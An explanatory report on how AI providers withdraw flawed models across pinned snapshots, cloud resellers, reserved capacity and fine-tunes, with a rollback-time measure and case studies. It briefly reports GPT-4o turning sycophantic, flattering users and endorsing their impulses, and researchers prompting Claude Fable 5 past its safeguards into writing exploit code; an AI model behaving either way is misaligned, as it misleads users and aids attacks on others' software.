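# Withdrawing a flawed AI model across pinned versions, cloud resellers and customer fine-tunes

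## What has to be switched off: versions, cloud copies and fine-tunes

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text with text, and increasingly with code or actions in other software. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The company that develops a commercial model (the provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) usually keeps the weights on servers and sells access by the request. A customer's software sends text over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and receives an answer.

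If a hosted model turns out to have a serious flaw, the provider can stop serving it without recalling anything from customers' premises. But a popular model runs in many places at once. Customers write one dated version into their software and test against it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell access on their own clouds, and some customers have trained their own variants. How much these arrangements slow a withdrawal depends on which copies exist and who controls each one.

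### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer uses an application to summarise claims letters. The application sends each letter to an endpoint, a web address where a server accepts requests, along with the name of the model to use. The kind of name depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a guide to the company's coding tool, lists a model name for Anthropic's own API, an "inference profile" for Amazon's Bedrock service, a "deployment name" for Microsoft Foundry and a version name for Google Cloud. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is called `gpt-6-astra` at OpenAI, while AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives `openai.gpt-6-astra` and two longer forms for Bedrock, all used at Amazon's own addresses. If the insurer reads that a model is flawed, it must first work out which line of its own code refers to that model.

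The endpoint also determines who runs the servers, which the cloud's brand doesn't reliably indicate. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* distinguishes platforms Anthropic operates from those a partner operates. Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft Foundry and on Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon runs it on Bedrock and sets its own retirement dates there. So two customers who both buy Claude through Amazon may depend on different companies to switch it off. Retirement dates for the same version can also differ by months. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for standard customers on 31 March 2026, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on its own API on 14 January 2027.

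Other software handles a customer's request before and after it reaches the model's weights. A router picks a server, safety classifiers (smaller models that look for forbidden content) may block the request or the answer, and sampling logic turns the model's probabilities into words. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises fixed weights for each model name, but the surrounding software can change, which occasionally makes a small difference to what the customer sees. OpenAI's practice allows larger differences. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had made them worse at reading images. OpenAI kept the same model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

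How far a flaw spreads depends on where it is. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* described models with the same snapshot date as identical on every platform, so a flaw in the weights is present in every copy. A flaw in the surrounding software may affect only one platform. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025; two of them did not affect the copies on other companies' clouds. Retiring the model would have been the wrong remedy for all three, since nothing was wrong with the weights.

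### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without the customer doing anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* lists `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` as the snapshot and `gpt-5.4` as the alias. Pinning means calling the snapshot instead of the alias, so that the model stays the same until the customer chooses to move.

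Providers encourage pinning. In *The next generation of Claude Models*, Anthropic recommended specific versions for production software (software that real users depend on) and aliases for experiments. It said it typically moved an alias within a week of a new snapshot's release. OpenAI's `chat-latest`, by contrast, follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November.

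A model's name no longer shows whether it is an alias or a pinned snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates from snapshot names with that generation. Anthropic calls it "a common misconception" that the newer undated names aren't pinned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also gives only an undated name under the heading for snapshots and aliases. Customers do get confused. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer with a dated GPT-5 mini snapshot in production asked whether the plain `gpt-5-mini` name would outlive it. OpenAI has scheduled both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

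On Microsoft's cloud, the customer makes this choice through a setting on each deployment, which is the customer's own named installation of a model. Microsoft offers three policies for standard deployments. The first moves the deployment whenever a new default version appears, so it behaves like an alias. The second keeps the deployment pinned to its version until that version expires, then moves it to the next. The third never upgrades the deployment, which returns errors once its version retires. The second policy avoids an outage when the version expires, but the customer may end up running a model it never tested.

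### Reserved capacity and fine-tunes

Most customers' requests go to a shared pool of servers, and the operator can change what the pool serves. Large customers often reserve capacity instead, which Amazon sells as provisioned throughput. AWS's *Increase model invocation capacity with Provisioned Throughput in Amazon Bedrock* describes it as a higher level of throughput at a fixed cost, billed hourly.

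When a version retires, Microsoft upgrades standard deployments automatically, region by region, but customers with provisioned deployments, which reserve capacity, must migrate by hand. Microsoft can shift the traffic of such a deployment over 20 to 30 minutes without downtime, so any long delay comes from the customer's testing and scheduling. Reserved capacity can also keep a model running after its official end. OpenAI defines shutdown as the point at which the standard API stops accepting requests for a model, but some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using it afterwards.

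Fine-tuned versions are another kind of copy. A customer supplies its own examples, such as past claims letters with approved summaries, and the provider or cloud company trains the base model further on them. The host serves the resulting variant under a separate name, either as a small add-on to the base weights or as a complete altered copy. The extra training may leave the base model's flaw unchanged, weaken it or worsen it, and only testing can show which. OpenAI shuts down fine-tunes on the same schedule as their base models, while Microsoft has a separate schedule for fine-tunes.

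### Four things a provider can do about a flaw

People use "rollback" and "withdrawal" for several different acts, and much of the disagreement over speed comes from mixing them up.

The mildest measure is for the provider to point the alias back to the previous snapshot, so that everyone who calls the alias gets the older model at their next request. This works only while somebody still serves the older snapshot, and it doesn't affect customers who have pinned the flawed one.

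A provider can keep the model in service and add a filter, either by putting a classifier in front of the model or by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text. Because the filter sits outside the weights, it can also cover customers on pinned versions, provided their requests pass through it. OpenAI's monitoring around GPT-6 Astra is a related tool, which can stop an agent's conversation for review. A filter doesn't remove the flawed behaviour from the model, so anyone who gets around the filter can still elicit it.

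A provider retires a snapshot on notice in two stages. At deprecation, it announces an end date. At retirement, requests begin to fail, with Anthropic's API returning error code 404 and Microsoft's returning 410. The notice period between them usually lasts months so that customers can test a replacement, and the flawed model remains available throughout.

In an emergency, providers can withdraw a model without the usual notice. OpenAI allows a faster timeline where "safety or compliance concerns" call for it, and Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency with shortened notice. The main example is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The burden falls on customers, whose pinned software stops working whether or not they have a substitute ready.

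### Measuring how long it takes

A useful measure has to cover every copy and has to accept any of these acts, so long as the act ends the flawed behaviour. For each copy, number *i*, add three durations:

Tᵢ = detectionᵢ + decisionᵢ + time to reachᵢ

Detection is the time from the first sign of the flaw until the people responsible know that it is real and affects this copy. Decision is the time they need to settle on a remedy, and it grows when two companies must agree. Time to reach is the time the remedy takes to get to that copy. The effective rollback time of the whole model is the largest of the Tᵢ, because until then at least one copy still produces the flawed behaviour.

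The maximum on its own can mislead. It gives the same answer whether the last copy handles half the world's requests or one forgotten application. More informative is the share of traffic that the flawed version still serves at time *t*. If wᵢ is the share of all requests that goes to copy *i*, then

S(t) = the sum of wᵢ over every copy with Tᵢ greater than t

An invented example with three copies shows the difference.

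| Copy | Share of traffic | Detection | Decision | Time to reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API, through an alias | 60% | 12 h | 6 h | 2 h | 20 h |
| Copy on a reseller's cloud | 30% | 12 h | 24 h | 24 h | 60 h |
| Fine-tune on reserved capacity | 10% | 48 h | 72 h | 120 h | 240 h |

The effective rollback time is 240 hours, or ten days, but the flawed share of traffic falls from 100% to 40% after 20 hours and to 10% after 60, where it stays for another week. Weighting each copy's total time by its share of traffic gives 12 + 18 + 24 = 54 hours. With steady traffic, users would receive as much flawed output as if every copy had run for 54 hours and then stopped. The fine-tune accounts for 24 of those hours, though it has only a tenth of the traffic. Halving the provider's own time would save only 6 hours and would not shorten the ten days.

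Which number matters more depends on the flaw. If the model gives ordinary users bad advice, harm roughly follows traffic, so S(t) is the better guide. If the model will help someone build a weapon, a person who wants that help can look for the last copy still running, so the maximum matters more. Traffic shares also shift during a withdrawal, as customers who lose one copy move to another.

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on a Friday and the company watched early use for two days. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. It began the full rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder's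 *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back overnight and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. The withdrawal took about four days from the end of the release, though the starting point is debatable because some of OpenAI's expert testers had found the model slightly "off" before launch. This was close to the easiest possible case, since OpenAI was changing its own product with no reseller in between.

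In 2025 Anthropic had to fix a routing bug on several platforms. From 5 August, the bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August; the peak on Bedrock was 0.18%. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary feedback, and it did not deploy a fix until 4 September. The fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September. Thirty of those 44 days passed before Anthropic had a fix to distribute, and Bedrock, the slowest cloud, added two days at the end. These proportions may not hold for a flaw in the weights, because the remedy may be a different model that customers have to test.

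These delays matter because developers rely in part on learning from real use. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI argued that its tests before release will not catch everything, that real use helps it find subtler problems, and that it will move quickly to fix them. Four views of withdrawal bear on whether "release, observe, repair" is a sound policy if repair is slow. The first is that withdrawal takes months, because customers pin versions and providers owe them notice. The second is that it takes hours when the flaw is grave enough. The third is that speed is mostly beside the point, since filters and other repairs deal with most flaws while the model stays in service. The fourth is that sudden replacement is itself a risk, because software tested against one model can fail with another. Some of these views are compatible, since withdrawal could take months for a mild flaw and hours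 for a grave one, and replacing a model that fast could still do damage.

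## The view that withdrawal takes months: notice periods and pinned versions

A provider can technically stop serving a model at any time. Those who say withdrawal takes months argue that the provider has promised customers not to do this, and that customers have built software that relies on the promise. Customers make this argument most strongly, mostly on the providers' own forums after receiving a retirement notice. Providers accept much of it in their written terms.

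### Why providers promise notice

OpenAI justifies its notice periods by the work customers have to do before switching. It advises them to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare answers, speed and cost. The insurer that summarises claims letters might have to rerun several thousand old letters and have staff check the results. A large firm may also need a new purchase approval or security review.

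Providers also want firms to be able to rely on them when planning. In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one participant asked Google to keep its cheap Flash-Lite models until a successor arrived at a similar price. The participant argued that ending them sooner would damage long-term trust in Google's plans.

Some customers have no replacement model available in the region they need. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer running a family wellness application said its data had to stay in Canada. Google had announced a change to the model's availability for October 2026, but the recommended replacements seemed to run only on global, American and European endpoints. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, a newer model, Gemini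 3.8 Flash, reached the Canadian region on 9 November, about three weeks after the date in Google's email to the customer. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, an Australian developer of voice agents wrote that Google was closing the only model in the region to new users, and that using a distant server would delay every spoken reply.

Other customers have a financial reason to resist losing a model because they have paid in advance for reserved capacity to run it. This reason is weaker on Microsoft's cloud, where customers can move reserved units from one model to another. A retirement there doesn't waste the money, although the customer must first make sure it has quota for the new model.

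### What the written terms promise

AWS has two sets of rules for Bedrock. *Model lifecycle* covers models launched there since 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers earlier ones. Google Cloud has a separate policy for its own Gemini models. The Microsoft and Google terms below date from May 2026, and the others from the autumn or later.

| Service | Notice before retirement | Other limits on the date |
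|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months for general models; at least 3 for specialised variants and image models; as little as about 2 weeks for previews | No minimum life stated |
| Anthropic-operated platforms | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Tentative earliest dates, usually a year after release |
| Microsoft Foundry | At least 60 days for general models; at least 30 for previews | Retirement set at launch, 18 months out (12 for some partners' models); closed to new customers at 12 months; no extensions |
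| Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 (AWS) | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | An earliest end date for each model, where one applies |
| Bedrock, earlier models (AWS) | At least 6 months | At least 12 months' availability; higher prices possible in the last 3 months or more |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | No minimum stated | Date announced once the next stable version is out; new access stops one month before retirement |

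The notice period understates the ordinary wait when a flaw appears early in a model's life. Let N be the notice period, M the minimum life the operator has promised and *a* the model's age when the provider decides to retire it. Then

ordinary wait = the larger of N and M − a

For an earlier Bedrock model, Amazon must keep the model available for at least 12 months after launch and give customers at least 6 months' notice before withdrawing it. If a flaw is found two months after launch, the ordinary wait is 10 months; if it is found after eight months, the wait is 6. Microsoft sets the retirement date at launch, so a model found to be flawed after two months would have 16 months left. Anthropic's formal notice period is 60 days, but withdrawing a new model that quickly would mean abandoning the tentative retirement date that customers have planned around.

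Some of the rules reduce a model's use before it is retired. Microsoft closes a version to new customers after a year and applies this to each subscription separately, so a company's new subscription doesn't inherit access from its older ones. AWS shuts out new customers as soon as the notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using the model. The 15-day rule would cut off an abandoned experiment but not a forgotten application that still sends a request every night.

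### Who moves before the end date

Customers leave a flawed version at different times between the announcement and the retirement date. On Microsoft's cloud, the timing depends largely on the upgrade setting of each standard deployment. If Microsoft makes a corrected version the new default, deployments that follow the default move to it, while those set to upgrade only at expiry, or never, keep running the flawed version until it retires.

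If these groups sent 30%, 60% and 10% of the traffic, the flawed version's share would fall to 70% after the default changed and stay there until the retirement date, unless customers switched manually. Pinning delays customers who could already switch, but no setting keeps a standard deployment running past the retirement date, which Microsoft sets.

An automatic upgrade can also leave customers little chance to test the new model. When Microsoft retired the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it upgraded standard deployments in eight regions to GPT-5.1. Until then, GPT-5.1 had not been available as a standard regional deployment anywhere, so customers could test it only on another deployment type, such as the global one.

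Customers who must move provisioned deployments by hand can set up a second deployment, test it and then shift traffic to it. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers moved. The replacement reaches the provisioned regions only about 30 days before the old model is retired. A customer can therefore know the retirement date a year and a half ahead but have only about a month to test the replacement on its own reserved capacity.

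Google has taken a different approach on the Gemini API, its direct service for developers. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2 November 2026 and said it would automatically route requests for them to newer models from 1 December, 29 days later. This weakens the case that pinning is itself an obstacle, because the provider controls which model responds to the name in the customer's code.

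### How much notice customers have received

The dates providers have actually set are less orderly than their terms.

| Model and service | Announced | End date | Notice | Stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenAI API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic API | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | 60 days |
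| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bedrock (AWS) | 8 October 2026 | 8 April 2027 | 182 days | 6 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Bedrock in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore (AWS) | 10 October 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 34 days | 6 months |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their mini versions, received about half the notice that OpenAI promises in its policy. The promised six months would have kept them running until 14 April 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an earlier 2026 version of the company's list, already included this promise. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice next to the dates.

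OpenAI most likely gave less notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than it had promised. Specialised variants get three months, but OpenAI's examples of that class are chat, coding and deep-research versions, and these two are general models. OpenAI also has an exception for safety and compliance, but it didn't cite the exception, and it would be unlikely to keep the models in service for three more months if the danger were urgent. VentureBeat reported in late 2025 that developers would have about three months to leave an earlier GPT-4o offering in the API, which is a partial precedent.

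OpenAI has sometimes given more notice than its terms require. It gave six months for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding variant for which the terms required three. It has also changed the terms. The earlier list promised three months for specialised variants without mentioning image models, but by November 2026 OpenAI had added them to that class. It had given six months' notice for GPT Image 1.5 in June, and gave three for GPT Image 2 in November.

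AWS's short notice for Claude 3 Haiku is also unexplained. Customers in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore got 34 days' formal notice, though they may have expected the retirement because AWS had retired the model in nine other commercial regions on 10 September after the full six months. AWS gave similar notice in some regions for several other old Claude models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired on its own platform in July 2025.

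Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period, but it now gives little more. Its four notices between January and October 2025 ran from 76 to 189 days, while the six since December 2025 have each run for 60 to 62 days. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 but in early December still listed its retirement date as "to be announced".

Google has often postponed model retirements. In March 2026 Google Cloud planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June, exactly a year after its release. In April it moved the date to 16 October, and by May it had changed this to "not before" 16 October. Google had meanwhile dropped its usual practice of setting an end date when it released a stable model. On 14 September, 18 days before Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was due to retire, Google postponed the retirement from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027, so customers who had hurried to finish migrating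 gained nothing by it.

Google can also withdraw models quickly. On 15 June 2026, it announced that three Imagen 4 image models would shut down on the Gemini API nine weeks later, on 17 August, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which mirrors the company's changelog.

OpenAI has also postponed a shutdown. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces one of the company's 2026 emails, lists the text-to-speech snapshot `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20` among models due to shut down on 23 July 2026. By November, OpenAI had listed the same snapshot for shutdown on 6 January 2027.

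This record gives the view mixed support. Notice usually lasts for months, and postponements can extend it. But OpenAI and AWS have both cut a six-month minimum sharply without publicly citing an emergency, so a provider may retire a model sooner than its stated minimum suggests.

### Access after the end date

Some customers may keep using a model after its public end date. AWS says requests to a retired model on Bedrock fail "unless there is a private arrangement between you and the provider". The provider is the model's developer, so a customer who wants to keep using a retired Claude model on Bedrock needs Anthropic's agreement. OpenAI directs customers who want dedicated capacity after a shutdown to its sales team. Neither AWS nor OpenAI says in its lifecycle terms how long such access can last or what it costs.

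Extended access on Bedrock is a public arrangement that applies before a model's end date. For earlier models, it follows at least three months of ordinary notice and lasts at least three more months, during which active users can continue but should expect higher prices, set by the model's developer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended access begins on 8 January 2027 and ends when the model is retired on 8 April, though Anthropic retired the same version on its own platforms on 30 November 2026. Higher prices should lead some customers to leave early, which would reduce the flawed model's share of traffic but not change its retirement date.

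The Canadian customer had received notice that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter Google's Extended Lifecycle Access in October 2026, but had to ask on the forum whether the model would stay available in Canada throughout. Microsoft does not grant any extensions.

A private arrangement can lengthen the effective rollback time because it adds a copy of the model that the public date doesn't cover. If a former customer keeps a model for another year, the maximum rollback time grows by a year, even if that customer sends a tiny share of the traffic. The provider negotiated the access itself, so this copy should be easier to find than every ordinary customer whose code still uses an old model name. Whether the provider can end the access at once depends on what the two sides agreed.

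### How many customers stay behind

The size of the delay depends on how much traffic remains on old snapshots, and public data on this are poor. Providers can count this traffic, since Anthropic lets each customer export its usage by model and access key, and OpenAI emails customers still using a deprecated model. But none of the five companies includes the overall share of traffic on old versions in its lifecycle terms, so outsiders can't calculate S(t), the flawed share of traffic over time, for a real retirement.

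The nearest figure comes from ChatGPT, where OpenAI said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day before it was removed from the app in February 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that share at about 100,000 people. It is a poor guide to the API, where the share left on an old model could be far larger. Most people in an app use whatever model it offers first, but a customer's software keeps calling a pinned snapshot until someone edits the code or the provider intervenes.

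Even a small group of users can delay a withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it announced the second and final removal. That removal took effect 15 days later, but OpenAI let business, enterprise and education customers keep GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, another seven weeks. These delays occurred in OpenAI's own app, where nobody had built production software around a pinned snapshot.

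### Terms for ordinary retirements

One objection is that providers wrote these terms for ordinary retirements. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and OpenAI cited reliability and a simpler choice of models in the email that included the text-to-speech snapshot. Six months' notice for an outdated but working model is weak evidence of what a provider would do if it learned that a model was dangerous. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to move faster for safety, security or compliance reasons.

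A notice period also doesn't oblige anyone to stay. If the insurer learned on Monday that its model was leaving exclusions out of claims summaries, it could start testing another on Tuesday. The slowest customers may stay for months if the provider judges a flaw too mild to invoke an exception. Withdrawal is then slow, because the model remains available to existing customers throughout the notice period, and those who miss the warning or can't find a replacement will keep using it.

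## The view that a dangerous model can be withdrawn in hours: safety exceptions and Claude Fable 5

People who say a dangerous model can be withdrawn in hours accept that providers have promised to give notice. But they see these as commercial promises with an exception for emergencies. In an emergency, whoever operates the servers can refuse every request for the model, including those from customers who pinned it. If the insurer's model turned out to be good at helping people break into computers, its provider wouldn't have to keep it running for six months while the insurer tested a replacement.

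The main evidence is Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Users lost the model less than five hours after a US government order reached the company. The same evening, Amazon posted a notice saying that Anthropic had asked it to cut off customers on its cloud too.

### The exits in the written terms

All of OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". OpenAI doesn't define a safety concern or set a shortest possible notice, so it decides when to give less notice and how much less.

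Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement with shortened notice" if a model has compliance or security issues. This is narrower than OpenAI's exception because it mentions security but not safety. It applies more clearly to a model that leaks data than to one that gives dangerous medical advice, though "compliance" could be read broadly. "Shortened notice" also suggests that customers would get some warning.

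Bedrock's terms vary by model. AWS has put OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol under OpenAI's lifecycle terms, including the exceptions for safety or compliance, and gives it no separate minimum period of availability. If OpenAI shortened the notice period on safety grounds, Bedrock customers could not rely on Amazon for a longer one. AWS lists no such exception with the notice periods for its other new models. Where a model has an earliest end date, AWS states without qualification that it will not reach its end of life before then.

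Amazon's right to withdraw those models early seems to come from its general contract terms. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, quotes a May 2026 version of the AWS Service Terms in *AWS Right to Modify or Discontinue Model Availability*. That version lets AWS discontinue any model on Bedrock "at any time with notice", but AWS has revised the document several times since, so the clause may have changed. An older customer agreement, on file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gave AWS a similar right to "change or discontinue any or all of the Service Offerings". A customer could argue that a specific promise of six months overrides such a general right, and the wording doesn't settle the point.

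These clauses permit a fast withdrawal but don't require one, so a provider that knew of a dangerous flaw could still give the ordinary six months' notice. Providers can also shorten notice without citing an exception, as OpenAI appears to have done with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. At the end of October, a customer objected on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Two weeks later the thread had no replies, and OpenAI had kept the January shutdown date.

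### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

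Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs what followed, mostly from unnamed sources in the government and close to Anthropic. Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and failed. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still in service when the deadline passed.

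Anthropic received the written order at 5:21pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

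Anthropic posted its notice of suspension, which covered its chat application and API, at 8:50pm, according to a copy on the outage-tracking site IsDown, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's notice followed at 9:26pm. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that AWS told customers Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". IsDown labels the first time as UTC, which is four hours ahead of Eastern time in June, and the second appears to be UTC too. Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm.

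Other companies sold access to the model inside their own products. GitHub (2026) suspended it across every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June, but didn't give the time. Google Cloud and Microsoft do not appear to have published dated notices of the cut-off. Microsoft (2026) confirmed later that month that Anthropic itself runs the model on Microsoft's cloud, so Anthropic could presumably disable that copy without waiting for Microsoft. On 30 June, Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) described other Claude models as newly available to all customers on Microsoft's cloud while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 remained suspended.

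Deciding took most of the time between the first warning and the cut-off. If Amazon made its call at 9pm on Thursday, the written order came just over 20 hours later and users lost the model 4 hours and 40 minutes after that, so the decision took about four-fifths of the total. The time detection took is unknown because Amazon wouldn't discuss the details. Amazon's notice came only 36 minutes after Anthropic's, which suggests that the reseller added little delay. But these are the times of the announcements, and the last server may have stopped answering at a different time. AWS reported a request from Anthropic rather than a completed shutdown.

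The decision took so long partly because the two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow bypass. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, had seen Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic, saying the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the model or pause access.

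### Errors for some customers, an older model for others

The effect on customers depended on how they accessed the model. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog and not a strong source, reported that Claude.ai and Anthropic's coding tool went back to the previous model, Opus 4.8, while API requests to Fable 5 returned errors. People chatting in the application could therefore continue with the older model. Pinning Fable 5 did not delay its withdrawal, so programs that had pinned it stopped working until somebody changed the model name in their code.

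GitLab, which makes software for programming teams, had offered Fable 5 in its chat assistant. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that users who selected the model on 13 June got an error, and failed requests piled up in the company's chat services. Engineers shipped a fix that removed Fable 5 from the product. Error rates fell, but users still had to pick another model by hand.

Gateways, which pass a customer's requests to models from several companies, faced the same problem. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know whether the model would come back. At 4:25am on 13 June, more than six hours after users elsewhere had lost Fable 5, Netlify reported that requests to the model were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a log of the incident, shows that Netlify marked the incident resolved two days later, when the model was still unavailable.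 These delays lengthened the disruption for customers but not the effective rollback time, since a failed request can't produce the flawed behaviour.

A gateway can make the failure easier to handle. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes a suspension on both its Anthropic and Bedrock routes. Requests for the model by name returned error code 410 and a message that it was no longer available, while the gateway's automatic routing skipped it. Customers who had pinned the model had to choose a substitute themselves. LLM Gateway attributed the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and didn't mention the government's order, so it may have had a separate cause.

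The withdrawal seems to have held. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, an independent monitor that tested Anthropic's API and the gateway OpenRouter every five minutes, still listed the model as suspended at its latest check and dated the outage from 12 June. Staff at the media and software company Every went back to Opus 4.8 or to OpenAI's Codex.

### The return on 1 July

Users were without Fable 5 for a little over 18 days. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own services on 1 July and said the three large clouds would follow "as quickly as possible".

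Every put the return at "3:30 ET" without saying whether that was morning or afternoon. It was probably morning, because *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) had reported global access restored by 12:20pm. But an engineer at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, received an answer from Fable 5 on Bedrock at 2:50am Eastern time, so at least one part of Amazon's service restored the model no later than Anthropic's own did.

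Other parts of Bedrock weren't working. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the engineer reached the model through a profile that sends requests to American data centres. The equivalent global profile returned a server error on three attempts from Virginia and a different error from Tokyo. Requests to a second Bedrock endpoint, Mantle, failed in all five regions tested with an error that the model did not exist, although AWS had given customers sample code for that endpoint at launch. A single cloud copy of a model can thus have several access routes that open at different times, and an operator withdrawing the model has to close all of them.

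| Service | First dated sign of withdrawal (Eastern time) | First dated sign of return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's applications and API | Notice at 8:50pm, 12 June | 1 July, probably 3:30am |
| Amazon Bedrock | Notice at 9:26pm, 12 June | One route working at 2:50am, 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June, hour not given | 1 July |
| Netlify's gateway | Failing requests reported at 4:25am, 13 June | None found |
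| Google Cloud | None found | None found |
| Microsoft Foundry | None found; still suspended on 30 June | None found |

GitHub announced on X that the model had returned to Copilot, and Amazon confirmed in an undated article that it was back on Bedrock. Google Cloud and Foundry customers regained access soon after 1 July, though the exact dates aren't public.

### How little depended on Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, many customers still couldn't use it. On Bedrock it was available in two regions, and AWS was opening access to accounts gradually. Customers there also had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, and at launch they had to do so by sending a command because Amazon's web console had no setting for it. GitHub was also rolling the model out gradually, and left it off for business customers until an administrator enabled it. Google Cloud had announced it only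 on 10 June, in a post by its vice-president Gerstenhaber (2026), *Claude Fable 5*.

The withdrawal was much easier than Anthropic's phrase "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" suggests, because few of those people can have built anything that needed the model. An insurer that reruns several thousand old claims letters before changing models, for example, would still have been testing Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. Customers had also had little time to reserve capacity for it or train their own variants, so the case offers almost no evidence about the copies that take longest to withdraw.

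Customers also had a familiar substitute in Opus 4.8, which was still in service and which many of them had been using the week before. Fable 5 was already designed to route certain risky requests to it. A withdrawal this sudden would have been much harder for the Canadian customer who couldn't find a replacement for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its own region.

The order also prevented negotiation. Amazon had raised the alarm itself and had no obvious reason to resist when Anthropic asked it to revoke access. If a provider withdrew a model on its own judgement, a reseller might first ask for evidence or for time to warn its customers. A provider that doubts a flaw is severe can also spend hours arguing about it, as Anthropic did that same Friday when it turned down a voluntary withdrawal. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update in April 2025 without an order, but it was only moving ChatGPT users back to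 an earlier version.

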